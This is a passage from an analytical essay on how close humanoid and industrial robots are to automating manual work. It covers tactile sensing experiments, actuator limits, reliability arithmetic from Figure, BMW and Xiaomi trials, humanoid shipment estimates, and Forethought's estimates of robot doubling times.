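Binder agrees that robot hands are much worse than human ones, but says this matters little for automating production. People with amputated arms farm, weld and do construction work with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable and give almost no sense of touch. People with permanently numb fingertips learn to guide their hands by eye, and even someone whose fingertips have just gone numb can hold a brimming glass without spilling it. Many jobs don't need a hand at all, because an engineer can mount the tool directly on the robot's arm.

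A reader had already raised a similar point with Brooks, citing a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity was very different from other people's and fell short of what factory work or nursing requires. He added that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking.

The match film is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had just lost a sense she had used all her life. *FELT* (2026), a study of touch in robots, includes a similar test. Across four tasks, such as inserting a tube and wiping with an eraser, a controller with touch succeeded in 62.5% of trials on average, and a controller trained on vision alone succeeded in 45%. When the researchers blanked out the touch signal of a controller trained with it, the average fell to 36%. These figures are rough, with only 20 trials per task,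 but they suggest that suddenly removing touch makes it look more necessary than it is.

Brooks and Binder also apply different tests. Brooks asks whether humanoids can do every manual task the way people do it now, because that is what their makers promise. Binder asks whether machines can build more machines, and he lets engineers change the job. Brooks himself gives an example that supports Binder. Soft packaging and suction cups were developed together, so warehouse robots can now pick up parcels without fingers.

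Brooks and Binder disagree about what current methods can learn. Brooks told a reader that robots trained in these ways won't be able to learn the tasks at any speed. Binder thinks simple grippers can already do a wide range of work and that AI is the main thing missing. AgiBot's 44% success rate on 100 tasks in new scenes suggests that the methods generalise further than Brooks allows, though this performance falls well short of the dexterity he describes.

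Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, but she wants to learn more about touch and other physical limits. In her conversation with Lee, she asks whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how. Her view contradicts Brooks's only if better software can make up for the missing signals.

The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times claims that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of human hands. But it also quotes Ludovic Righetti of New York University as saying that they can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. If dexterity includes fine control of grip and force, a robot hand that feels so much less than a human hand can't be as dexterous. Rich Walker, a director of the hand-maker Shadow Robot, says in ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of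 slip* (2026) that "movement alone is not dexterity". The Economist's claim is plausible if it refers only to the range and speed of finger movements, in which case it doesn't contradict Brooks.

### Experiments with and without touch

In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 trials on a real robot arm at the Toyota Research Institute. Each of the gripper's two fingers had a cheap pad with 512 pressure-sensing points. For each task, the team trained controllers with and without touch data on the same 200 or so demonstrations. On three tasks, they also compared controllers with and without a wrist camera. The other cameras stayed on throughout.

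| Task | No wrist camera: vision only | No wrist camera: with touch | Wrist camera: vision only | Wrist camera: with touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a pen out of an opaque bag | 22% | 82% | 50% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 47% | 33% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 72% | 47% | 65% |

*Success rates over 60 trials each, from Yang and colleagues.*

Touch made no difference to placing a rigid block, which the cameras could see well. It helped most when the robot had no wrist camera, so a better-placed camera could probably have provided some of the same information. Still, replacing the wrist camera with touch sensing improved results on all three tasks, though the difference for the plug could be due to chance. The study used one robot, one kind of sensor and one training run per controller.

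Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?*, used a different sensor, a soft rubber fingertip with a small camera inside that tracks dots in the rubber. Over 90 trials per controller, success rose from 58% with vision alone to 79% with all the touch information. It was 74% when the only touch information was the movement of the dots, which shows how the object drags the rubber sideways. Sideways drag therefore seems worth measuring as well as pressure.

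Touch sensors help only if the controller can use their readings. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers on six tasks from a benchmark of everyday jobs, which includes plugging in chargers and turning door handles. Controllers with vision alone struggled to detect or respond to contact, but adding touch produced no meaningful improvement. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the sensors covered too little of the gripper and that the controllers couldn't translate touch readings into the right movement.

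GPT-6 Astra has some of that ability without special training. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, gave the model a few demonstrations and images from simulated touch sensors. Touch raised its success rate from 76% to 94% on one set of tasks, but only from 81% to 82% on another. Even without touch, Astra beat the best published scores of specialist controllers that used touch. This supports Cotra's emphasis on brains, although most tasks had only ten trials and simulators reproduce contact poorly.

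Ordinary images contain some information about touch. *Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026) describes a network that learns to predict touch signals from images, so that the robot can later work without touch sensors. The predictions recovered a substantial part of the benefit of real sensors. They can't help with a bolt that no camera can see, and training the network still requires real touch data.

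*ViTacWorld* (2026) comes closest to testing Brooks's claim about scaling. It used a world model to generate extra training recordings with both pictures and touch, then trained versions of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 with and without the touch signals. Across four tasks on real robots, two rounds of extra data raised the touch version's average success rate by 36.5 percentage points, from 43% to 79.5%. The vision-only version gained almost as much, 34.5 points, but remained behind on every task.

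These results support Brooks's view that touch matters, especially for contact that is hidden from view, but they don't show that robots need anything like a human hand's 17,000 receptors. Each pad in the Toyota experiments had about half as many sensing points as a human fingertip has receptors, while the older hands that Inference Magazine describes had 17 or 94 sensors in the whole hand. So the number of sensors at the fingertip may no longer be the main problem. Human skin also detects vibration, stretch and temperature, and it covers the palm and the sides of the fingers.

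### What a teleoperated robot proves

Binder also cites teleoperation as evidence about robot bodies. A remote operator has used 1X's humanoid NEO to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry, and an early version cooked a steak dinner.

If an operator fails to button a shirt with a robot, the robot's fingers may be too thick, but the operator may also have a poor view, or controls that only open and close the hand. Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, says that operators usually get no feedback about force at the wrist and no sense of touch, and he guesses that they work to within 1 to 3 centimetres. If an operator succeeds despite these handicaps, the robot's body can do the task. The tasks that operators have managed are therefore a lower bound on the range of tasks the body can do, though not on how reliably it can do them. A controller connected directly to the robot's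 sensors might manage more.

In *Robotic Dexterity* (2024), Jenny Read, who directs ARIA's programme on robot hands, gives another reason for caution. She argues that the human brain is so adaptable that it can get useful work out of poor hardware. Engineers who see a person operating a robot successfully may decide that its hardware is good enough, then spend heavily on software to solve a problem that a better finger would have avoided. In animals, the body handles part of the control. A soft fingertip, for example, moulds itself to an object without instructions from the brain.

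Read's objection does little to weaken Binder's forecast, because Binder assumes an AI about as adaptable as the operator. The objection matters more to companies that want to sell robots before such an AI exists, since a robot with a better body could work with a less capable controller.

### Strength in a small space

Binder notes that industrial arms can carry up to 2,300 kilograms. Fitting enough strength into something the size of a hand is harder. Inference Magazine gives payloads of 9 kilograms for NASA's Robonaut 2 hand and 4 kilograms for a Shadow hand, both older designs, compared with at least 20 kilograms in each hand for an average man.

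Electric motors are part of the reason. A motor's torque, or turning force, is proportional to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Gripping twice as hard therefore produces four times as much heat, even when nothing is moving. Small motors also produce less torque for their weight. Halving every dimension of a motor cuts its weight to an eighth but its torque to about a sixteenth, if the magnets are equally strong and each square millimetre of wire carries the same current.

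Gearboxes make up for a motor's low torque by reducing speed. With a 100-to-1 gearbox, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint and delivers nearly 100 times the torque, less some friction. But anyone pushing on the joint has to overcome 10,000 times the motor's inertia, because the ratio multiplies both the speed the motor must reach and the torque needed to get it there. The finger therefore hardly gives when it bumps into something, and the gear teeth take the shock. Friction in the gears also makes it hard to use the motor's current to detect a light touch.

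Designers can instead put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, much as tendons do. Binder sees progress in these tendon-driven hands, but says no actuator yet combines strength, precision and give as well as the human arm does. The whole assembly can also be heavy, and the arm has to carry it as well as whatever the hand picks up. Shadow Robot's *ICRA 2026 Recap* lists the company's current five-fingered hand, which has 24 movements, at 4.3 kilograms.

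Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s, and factories have little reason to pay for fingers where jaws will do the job. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of parallel-jaw gripper.

### Batteries and wear

A bigger battery makes a robot heavier, and a heavier robot uses more power. Suppose that a robot weighs 50 kilograms without its battery, that its power use is proportional to its total weight, and that a 5-kilogram battery lasts two hours. Running time is then proportional to

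*b* / (50 + *b*)

where *b* is the weight of the battery in kilograms. A 10-kilogram battery would last about 3 hours 40 minutes rather than four hours, and a 15-kilogram battery about five hours rather than six. The loss is modest in this example, but a walking robot might also need stronger motors and legs to carry the extra weight.

ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on* says that robots use far more energy than necessary to move around and waste much of it as heat. The programme team wants robots that can work for hours over rough ground. Battery life matters much less in a factory, where a fixed robot can run from the mains and a mobile one can swap batteries.

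Wear affects every robot. The New York company Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to The Economist's article, though this is a design target and not a test result. A joint that bent once every two seconds for 16 hours a day would reach 20 million bends in just under two years. Motors, gears and fingertips also have to last. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades and can heal a cut finger.

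### Robots that fall over

Brooks also objects to humanoids that walk on two legs. People store energy in their tendons and reuse it at the next step. Today's walking robots are much stiffer, and when they start to lose their balance, powerful motors pump energy into the legs to keep them upright. If the robot falls anyway, its legs can swing fast and hit anyone nearby hard.

The danger grows quickly with size. If a robot's proportions stay the same, its mass grows with the cube of its height, and Brooks concludes that a robot twice as tall needs eight times the energy to move in the same way. That figure is right for parts moving at the same speed. He adds that the real figure could be higher, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only with the square of height, so a larger robot needs proportionally thicker legs. If the robot topples over, it releases 16 times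 the energy, because eight times the mass falls from twice the height.

Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-sized walking robot. One commenter, who appeared to work for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, replied that industry already accepts robots that work behind barriers, and that a version able to work safely among people was about two years away. Brooks replied that he doubted it would come that soon.

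This objection applies to legged robots, and a wheeled base avoids much of the danger. Brooks has a commercial interest in that conclusion because his company builds wheeled warehouse robots, but the physics doesn't depend on it. Reflex's two-metre humanoid also has a wheeled base. Legs are still useful on stairs and broken ground, so the problem is more serious for homes and building sites than for a new factory with a flat floor.

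### Artificial muscles and electronic skin

ARIA is funding attempts to fix several of these weaknesses at once. Its programme began with £57 million, according to the University of Cambridge's *Three Cambridge robotics projects part of £57m ARIA programme*. ARIA's *Robot Dexterity* now gives a budget of £94 million and lists 26 selected teams. The agency first focused on components and has since begun funding complete systems for use outside the laboratory.

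Several teams want to replace the electric motor. Artimus Robotics is developing actuators made of soft, fluid-filled pouches with electrodes on them. A voltage squeezes the electrodes together and pushes the fluid aside, so the pouch changes shape and pulls like a muscle. The company told ARIA that its actuators produced ten times as much force for their weight as they had when the project began, and that it had built a first hand with them. It gave no absolute figure, so it is unclear whether they now outperform motors. Other teams are trying to do without most gearboxes, either with arrangements of magnets or with clutches that let many joints share one gearbox.

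Touchlab, another of the teams, makes a flexible skin called TACTO that measures how force is spread across a fingertip. It is meant to detect the first tiny movement of an object about to slip, so that the hand can tighten its grip in time. In one experiment, a robot with this skin held a piece of melting ice. Touchlab's founder, Zaki Hussein, told ARIA that useful slip detection may not need the most elaborate hardware, but that robots still lack models to interpret touch across many objects and tasks. The skin also has to cover more than the fingertips without becoming fragile.

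Touchlab and Shadow Robot fitted the skin to Shadow's hand and demonstrated it repeatedly at a robotics conference in June 2026. Walker's preferred test of progress is unscrewing bottle lids. The hand has to find the bottle, grip it, twist the lid, feel whether it has moved and try again if it hasn't. He thinks a robot might do this once in a carefully arranged demonstration, but he considers it much harder to do reliably with bottles of different sizes and materials.

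## Reliability in factories and unfamiliar homes

Even a robot that can unscrew 98 bottle lids out of 100 may be unreliable at most jobs, because they have many steps and one failed step can spoil the whole job.

### Long jobs and small errors

Suppose a job has *n* steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability *p*, and any failure ends the job. Then

chance of finishing = *p*^*n*

A robot that succeeds at each step 98% of the time finishes a ten-step job about 82% of the time and a fifty-step job about 36% of the time. To finish the fifty-step job 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at about 99.9% of steps, failing at about one in 1,000 instead of one in 50.

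In January 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, showed a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The Decoder reports that the robot performed 61 consecutive actions over four minutes without human help. A robot that succeeded at 98% of its actions would complete all 61 about 29% of the time, and one that succeeded at 95% would do so about 4% of the time. The video is therefore good evidence that the robot rarely fails at a single action, but it doesn't show that the robot usually finishes the job.

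The formula is too gloomy for a robot that can correct its mistakes. Suppose the robot notices and can undo 90% of its failures, and tries each of those steps once more. Its success rate per step becomes

0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.998

and it finishes the fifty-step job 89% of the time instead of 36%. Without any recovery, it would have to make about one-eighth as many mistakes to do as well. If it can notice and undo only half of its failures, it finishes 60% of the time.

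Companies can train robots to recover from mistakes. Figure removed slow and failed demonstrations from its training data but deliberately kept those in which the demonstrator corrected a mistake, according to its *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*. But a robot can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking an egg, and it can't correct a failure it doesn't notice, as with the faulty checker in the *SEAR* experiments.

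The formula also treats failures as independent, although they tend to cluster in difficult places. If a robot succeeds at every step in half of all homes and at 96% of steps in the other half, it still averages 98% per step. But it finishes a fifty-step job 56% of the time, because all its failures happen in the second half.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published a much more informative test than the dishwasher video. Robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes they had never entered. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

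Figure had first trained the model on Index, its collection of videos of human behaviour. People record these videos with a phone app and wearable cameras (Леви, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*). For comparison, Figure trained a second version on the same recordings of the three chores but without Index. That version completed 35 trials. Figure's announcement gives this as 9% of trials, but *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) points out that the company's own chart works out at 8.3%.

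Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the scoring rules Figure set in advance. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel with the corners within an inch of each other. To make a bed, it had to get the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and smooth the cover. There was no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety.

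| Chore | Without Index | With Index | Success per item without Index | Success per item with Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 | 54% | 89% |
| Putting away 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 | 81% | 94% |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 | 58% | 91% |

*Trial counts from 박정환. The success rates per item are calculated from them, assuming independent failures, 14 toys per room, and four items per bed (two pillows and two duvet corners).*

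The robot had its lowest overall score on the toys, at 40%, because there were more of them. It probably handled each toy more reliably than it handled towels or bedding. Training on Index cut the failure rate per toy by about two-thirds, which made the robot eight times as likely to finish a room. To finish 95% of rooms, it would need to succeed with 99.6% of toys, or fail about one-seventeenth as often as it does now. These figures already include some recovery from mistakes, because 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, says the model can correct itself and retry.

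The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had collected training data elsewhere for each chore and used a separate version of the controller for each one. It kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of that data, and had an AI model and then people check for overlap. The result is therefore good evidence that a learned skill can carry over to a new home. General manipulation would also require robots to learn new chores without more data, and the result provides little evidence about whether they can.

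None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, according to 爱范儿, so the model seems to have benefited from watching people do other things. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), describes a Toyota Research Institute comparison that found a similar benefit from broad training. Across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs, a broadly trained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks.

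Figure designed and ran the home trials itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed them. The fixed rules and the comparison make the trials more convincing than most company demonstrations. The company's leaders also stressed that the robot had successes in every home, but this is a much weaker claim, since the robot had an average of 14 trials per home in which to succeed. According to Market Business News, Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

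Owners of NEO, a home robot that 1X sells for $20,000, can schedule a remote expert to supervise jobs that the robot hasn't learned or that are too complicated for it. 爱范儿 reports that almost any fairly complex job, such as fetching water from the fridge, still needs one of 1X's operators to take control with a virtual-reality headset. Remote operators could make the service reliable before the robot can work reliably on its own, but they save labour only if they spend less time on a job than the owner would have.

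### What 98% means on a production line

Robots can work reliably more easily in factories, because the same parts arrive in the same positions all day. In 2025 Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, spent about ten months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where a conventional industrial robot welded them. BMW said Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Market Business News. BMW also added safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage.

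The totals average 72 parts an hour, but they don't show how often people had to help. Assembly Magazine lists the project's goals: loading the parts within 37 seconds, completing the whole cycle in 84 seconds, and a 99% success rate per shift. The project also had a goal for human interventions. At this pace, a robot that placed exactly 99% of parts correctly would misplace about seven in a ten-hour shift.

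Assembly Magazine also says the robots ran ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. But 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts, and ten months have over 200 weekdays, so the robots can't have worked full shifts throughout. BMW was satisfied enough to continue. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* quotes BMW's head of production control and logistics as looking forward to using the successor, Figure 03, to put parts in the right order for the assembly line.

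Xiaomi says its humanoid robot succeeded 90.2% of the time in an early run fitting nuts in its car factory, where it worked alone for three hours with a 76-second cycle (eWeek, *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*). After four months of improvements, the company put the success rate at 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers (TechNode, 2026). The rate was 90% for two newer tasks, sorting flexible side panels and folding parts boxes.

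Whether 98% is good enough depends partly on speed, since a faster robot has more chances to fail each hour. If a cycle takes *T* seconds, then

failures per hour = (3,600 / *T*) × (1 − success rate)

China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), reports that four humanoid robots on an electronics line in Nanchang take about 18 seconds per cycle and succeed more than 98.5% of the time. Staff at an exhibition stand told Leikeji, a Chinese technology outlet, that another system unloaded cartons in a warehouse for eight hours, taking 28 seconds per carton with a 95.8% success rate.

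| Robot's job | Reported success | Seconds per cycle | Failures per robot per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting nuts at Xiaomi, early run | 90.2% | 76 | 4.6 | eWeek |
| Fitting nuts at Xiaomi, July 2026 | 98% | 76, if unchanged | 0.9 | TechNode |
| Picking and placing in Nanchang | over 98.5% | about 18 | under 3 | CGTN |
| Unloading cartons | 95.8% | 28 | 5.4 | Leikeji |

The exhibition staff also gave a success rate of 94.3% for robots that pick up more than a dozen kinds of small component at Zhejiang Zhaofeng, a Chinese manufacturer. At one component every 40 seconds, that would mean about five failures an hour.

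Suppose an attendant needs two minutes to clear each failure. In the early run, Xiaomi's robot would have needed about nine minutes of attention per hour, so one person could have looked after six robots at most. At a 98% success rate, the same person could look after about thirty, or somewhat fewer in practice because two robots sometimes fail at once. A factory can save labour with imperfect robots, and each improvement in reliability saves more. An unnoticed failure is worse, because a missing nut may take far more than two minutes to fix if it reaches a finished car.

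Every success rate in the table comes from a company, its exhibition staff or state media, and they may not all count success in the same way. Dropping a nut and then fitting it on a second try could count as either a success or a failure. Some claims cover only part of the job. Eight AgiBot robots worked around the clock on a tablet production line from 23 to 28 June 2026, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) gives a success rate of 100%. That rate is for telling good tablets from faulty ones, but the robots' main job was to load, unload and move them.

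### Outside assessments

Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes the company's parcel-sorting system as "approaching human-level dexterity and speed". Rivière and Denain reviewed an uncut, hour-long video of a Figure robot sorting parcels and judged the robot roughly four times slower than an average worker. They put its reliability at over 95% and said it usually recovered from difficulties. They report that robots generally take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but they don't think this is the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day.

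Rivière and Denain found that robots were most reliable in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, picks and stows items ranging from books to bags of sweets, and calls for a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that deployments like these are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. The estimate doesn't come only from the sellers. Both machines were built for a narrow job, and Vulcan works in an area that people don't enter.

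Robots do much worse in tests that cover many tasks. Alibaba's Qwen model led its category in RoboChallenge, which uses real robots, with a success rate of only 45%. Robots' Last Exam uses simulated jobs, and no language model completed any of them with the two-armed robot.

Neither result predicts how well a robot would do at one factory station after months of adjustment. Leju Robot, which makes the Kuavo humanoid, complains that most public benchmarks use household and tabletop tasks, whereas factories need narrow tolerances and high, repeatable success rates. But a robot that reaches 98% after four months at one station may need months more at the next. Rivière and Denain consider this the main bottleneck. They found that few demonstrations test whether a skill carries over to new objects, places or tasks, and they advise against assuming it does.

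### The Humanoid Olympic Games

In September 2025 Benjie Holson published the Humanoid Olympic Games, a list of increasingly difficult chores for humanoid robots. The chores included opening a door with a round doorknob, and frying an egg and putting it on a plate. Holson said in IEEE Spectrum that simple laundry folding happens to suit current techniques, and that researchers would have to invent new techniques to make robots useful for general purposes.

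The creator of a test for humanoid robots expected home robots to take another 15 years, but robots beat his test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence needed only an existing model and a little extra training for the chores it attempted, so the techniques for those chores already existed.

Robots still need to do the chores dependably and with unfamiliar objects. At Physical Intelligence's average success rate of 52%, a robot would complete five such chores in a row only about 4% of the time. Rivière and Denain looked closely at the company's demonstration with a key, a task that Holson considers extremely hard without force sensing. The robot took about five times as long as a person. It turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular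 locks.

Robots were further behind on longer jobs when Rivière and Denain published their review in February 2026. No robot had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or salad. A robot in Berkeley came closest to assembling flat-pack furniture, but it only positioned one kind of plank while a person drove the screws. Robots had plugged cables into easily reached ports, in one case without a failure, but none had tried to connect the cables inside a cramped computer case.

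Rodney Brooks described a related mistake to Scientific American after a robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026. He said that people who see a robot do one thing well wrongly assume that it has a person's general competence. His warning applies to Holson's list too, since a person who can open one lock can open most others, but a robot may not be able to. Holson knows these problems well, yet his forecast failed within months, so a list of chores that robots can't yet do is poor evidence of how long they will take to learn them.

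### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Driverless cars worked most of the time long before people could depend on them. In 2007 six cars completed the Urban Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held on mock city streets. Google began its own project in 2009, which later became Waymo. In 2020, thirteen years after the contest, Waymo opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the general public in part of the Phoenix area, but most cities still had no such service.

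Much of that time went on rare situations, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. A car can drive for months without meeting a particular one, so engineers take a long time to find the problem and to show that they have fixed it. To be 95% confident that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Xiaomi's robot, with its 76-second cycle, could make that many in less than three days of continuous work. American drivers travel very roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so a driverless fleet would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse.

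Robots don't have to meet that standard for most manual work, because their mistakes are usually less serious. A factory can put a robot behind a barrier, let it retry and call somebody when it gets stuck. In a home, a badly folded towel does no harm. Rivière and Denain think that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability could find a large market even at about $20,000. Helix 2.5 is well short of that reliability, but it would have much further to go if household robots had to be as safe as taxis.

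Robots are harder to perfect than self-driving cars for other reasons too. Cars were already a mature product when Google started, so it mainly had to add sensors, computers and software, but robot hands still need work. Robots also have to touch things hundreds of times an hour, whereas a car's main task is to avoid contact. Waymo could perfect a single task, driving, in one area before opening the next. A company that sells home robots has to make each new chore reliable, and it can't map every customer's home in advance or stop customers from moving the furniture.

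## Building enough robots

Even a robot that could do every chore would replace few workers until factories had made millions of them. Robot makers shipped about 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Some writers expect production to grow very quickly once robots can build more robots and robot factories.

### The robots that exist now

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) press release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots that year, 59% of them in China, but the total rose by only about 400,000, so they must have retired some 200,000 old ones. At the current growth rate of 9% a year, the total would double in about eight years. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International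 Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) gives a world average of one robot for every 66 manufacturing employees (152 per 10,000). South Korea has about one for every nine.

Humanoids are far rarer, and estimates of their number vary widely. IFR counted about 7,000 sales in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. For the same year, the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), Counterpoint about 16,000 (Gizmochina, 2026) and IDC about 18,000 (CGTN). Much of the difference comes from differing definitions. IFR leaves out consumer and military robots, and LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) says the 7,000 are all taller than 140 centimetres. Many humanoids are smaller. Of the roughly 5,200 that AgiBot shipped in 2025, by IDC's count, only 1,300 were full-size.

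ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counts only Chinese makers. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to IT之家's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

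Counterpoint's and IDC's estimates differ more than their totals suggest. Counterpoint attributes about 16,700 robots to the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, which leaves roughly 5,300 for everyone else. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*, a Turkish news report, gives IDC's figure for the two as about 13,600, which leaves more than 11,000 for everyone else. Unitree also objects to including AgiBot's wheeled models in the count, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

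China's share also depends on whether it measures production or purchases. Chinese companies made more than 95% of the humanoids in IDC's count. The 77.9% in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) is the share that customers in China bought.

Few of these robots do ordinary work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments were for entertainment, data production or research. Another 19% were for guiding people in public places, about 13% for manufacturing and 5% for logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received only about 4,000 humanoids in six months. IDC similarly puts research, education, performances and government data-collection centres at 69%, down from 83.8% in 2025.

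TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports a conflicting estimate from Smart Analytics Global, which puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%. "Commercial" might include greeting customers in a shop, which would explain part of the conflict. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, says many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that carmakers were trying them in single or sometimes double digits. Her account fits the other two estimates better. Even Shanghai's official target is only 8,000 humanoids on production lines by 2028, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*.

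Prices have fallen quickly. Yeniçağ reports that the average cost of a humanoid dropped from $37,000 to $29,600. The second figure equals IDC's total revenue divided by the number of robots, so it is an average selling price, which falls when customers switch to smaller models. The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times reports that Unitree's average price fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000). It also compares a research humanoid that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s with an equivalent Chinese machine that now costs about $50,000.

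Industrial arms cost about as much as humanoids. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion. Dividing that by the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024 gives roughly $31,000 each, excluding the much larger cost of integrating them.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's research note, divide the industrial explosion into three stages, beginning with AI-directed human labour.

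In the second stage, autonomous factories build more factories and robots. The factories could reproduce as a group, although no single robot would copy itself. For example, one factory might make motors and another the machines that wind them. Many robots might be humanoid at first, because most existing equipment suits human bodies, but designers would gradually drop that constraint.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build larger structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up again here because smaller things are quicker to build, much as bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms.

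The robot doubling time is the time a stock of robots and factories needs to produce an equal additional stock. Going from 100,000 robots to a billion takes a little over 13 doublings. That would take about 13 years if the stock doubled every year, or about 80 years if it doubled every six years, which is Forethought's figure for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

### How soon a robot could pay for another

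To estimate the doubling time, Davidson and Hadshar imagine robots that can do every physical task as well as a person, cost as much as today's robots and have AI to control them. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and they assume it would be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. They take its price to be $100,000:

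doubling time = price / value of a year's work = 100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years

That is a payback period of five months. Binder calculates a shorter one by assuming a cheaper robot. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

Neither calculation accounts for building new factories. The price of a robot already includes some of the cost of the factory that made it, but that cost is spread over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of factories also has to double every year, each factory must earn back its cost in one year, so that part of the price rises tenfold.

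A simplified version of the calculation shows the effect. Let *F* be the part of the $100,000 price that pays for the factory, and *T* the doubling time in years. A robot's work over *T* years then has to cover the rest of its price plus the faster factory payments:

240,000 × *T* = (100,000 − *F*) + *F* × 10 / *T*

*T* is 1.1 years if *F* is $20,000 and about 1.5 years if *F* is $50,000. It would be 2 years if the factory accounted for the whole price. Forethought also estimates one to two years. It adds that building quickly costs more, and that a five-month doubling time would require building factories in weeks instead of a year or two.

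AI would also make robots cheaper. If half the cost of a robot currently pays for human thinking, such as design and management, nearly free AI labour would halve the price. Davidson and Hadshar also halve their doubling time, which brings it back to about a year or less. This slightly overstates the effect, because faster doubling raises the factory payments again. In the example with *F* at $50,000, halving both parts of the price cuts the doubling time from about 19 months to 13.

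They put more weight on a second method, which compares the value of an industry's equipment and buildings with the value it adds each year. In 2022 US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. If all that value became new capital, the stock would double in 5.4 / 2.6, or about two years. The note gives both amounts in billions, which doesn't change the ratio, but they must be trillions because manufacturing is roughly a tenth of an economy that produces more than $25 trillion a year.

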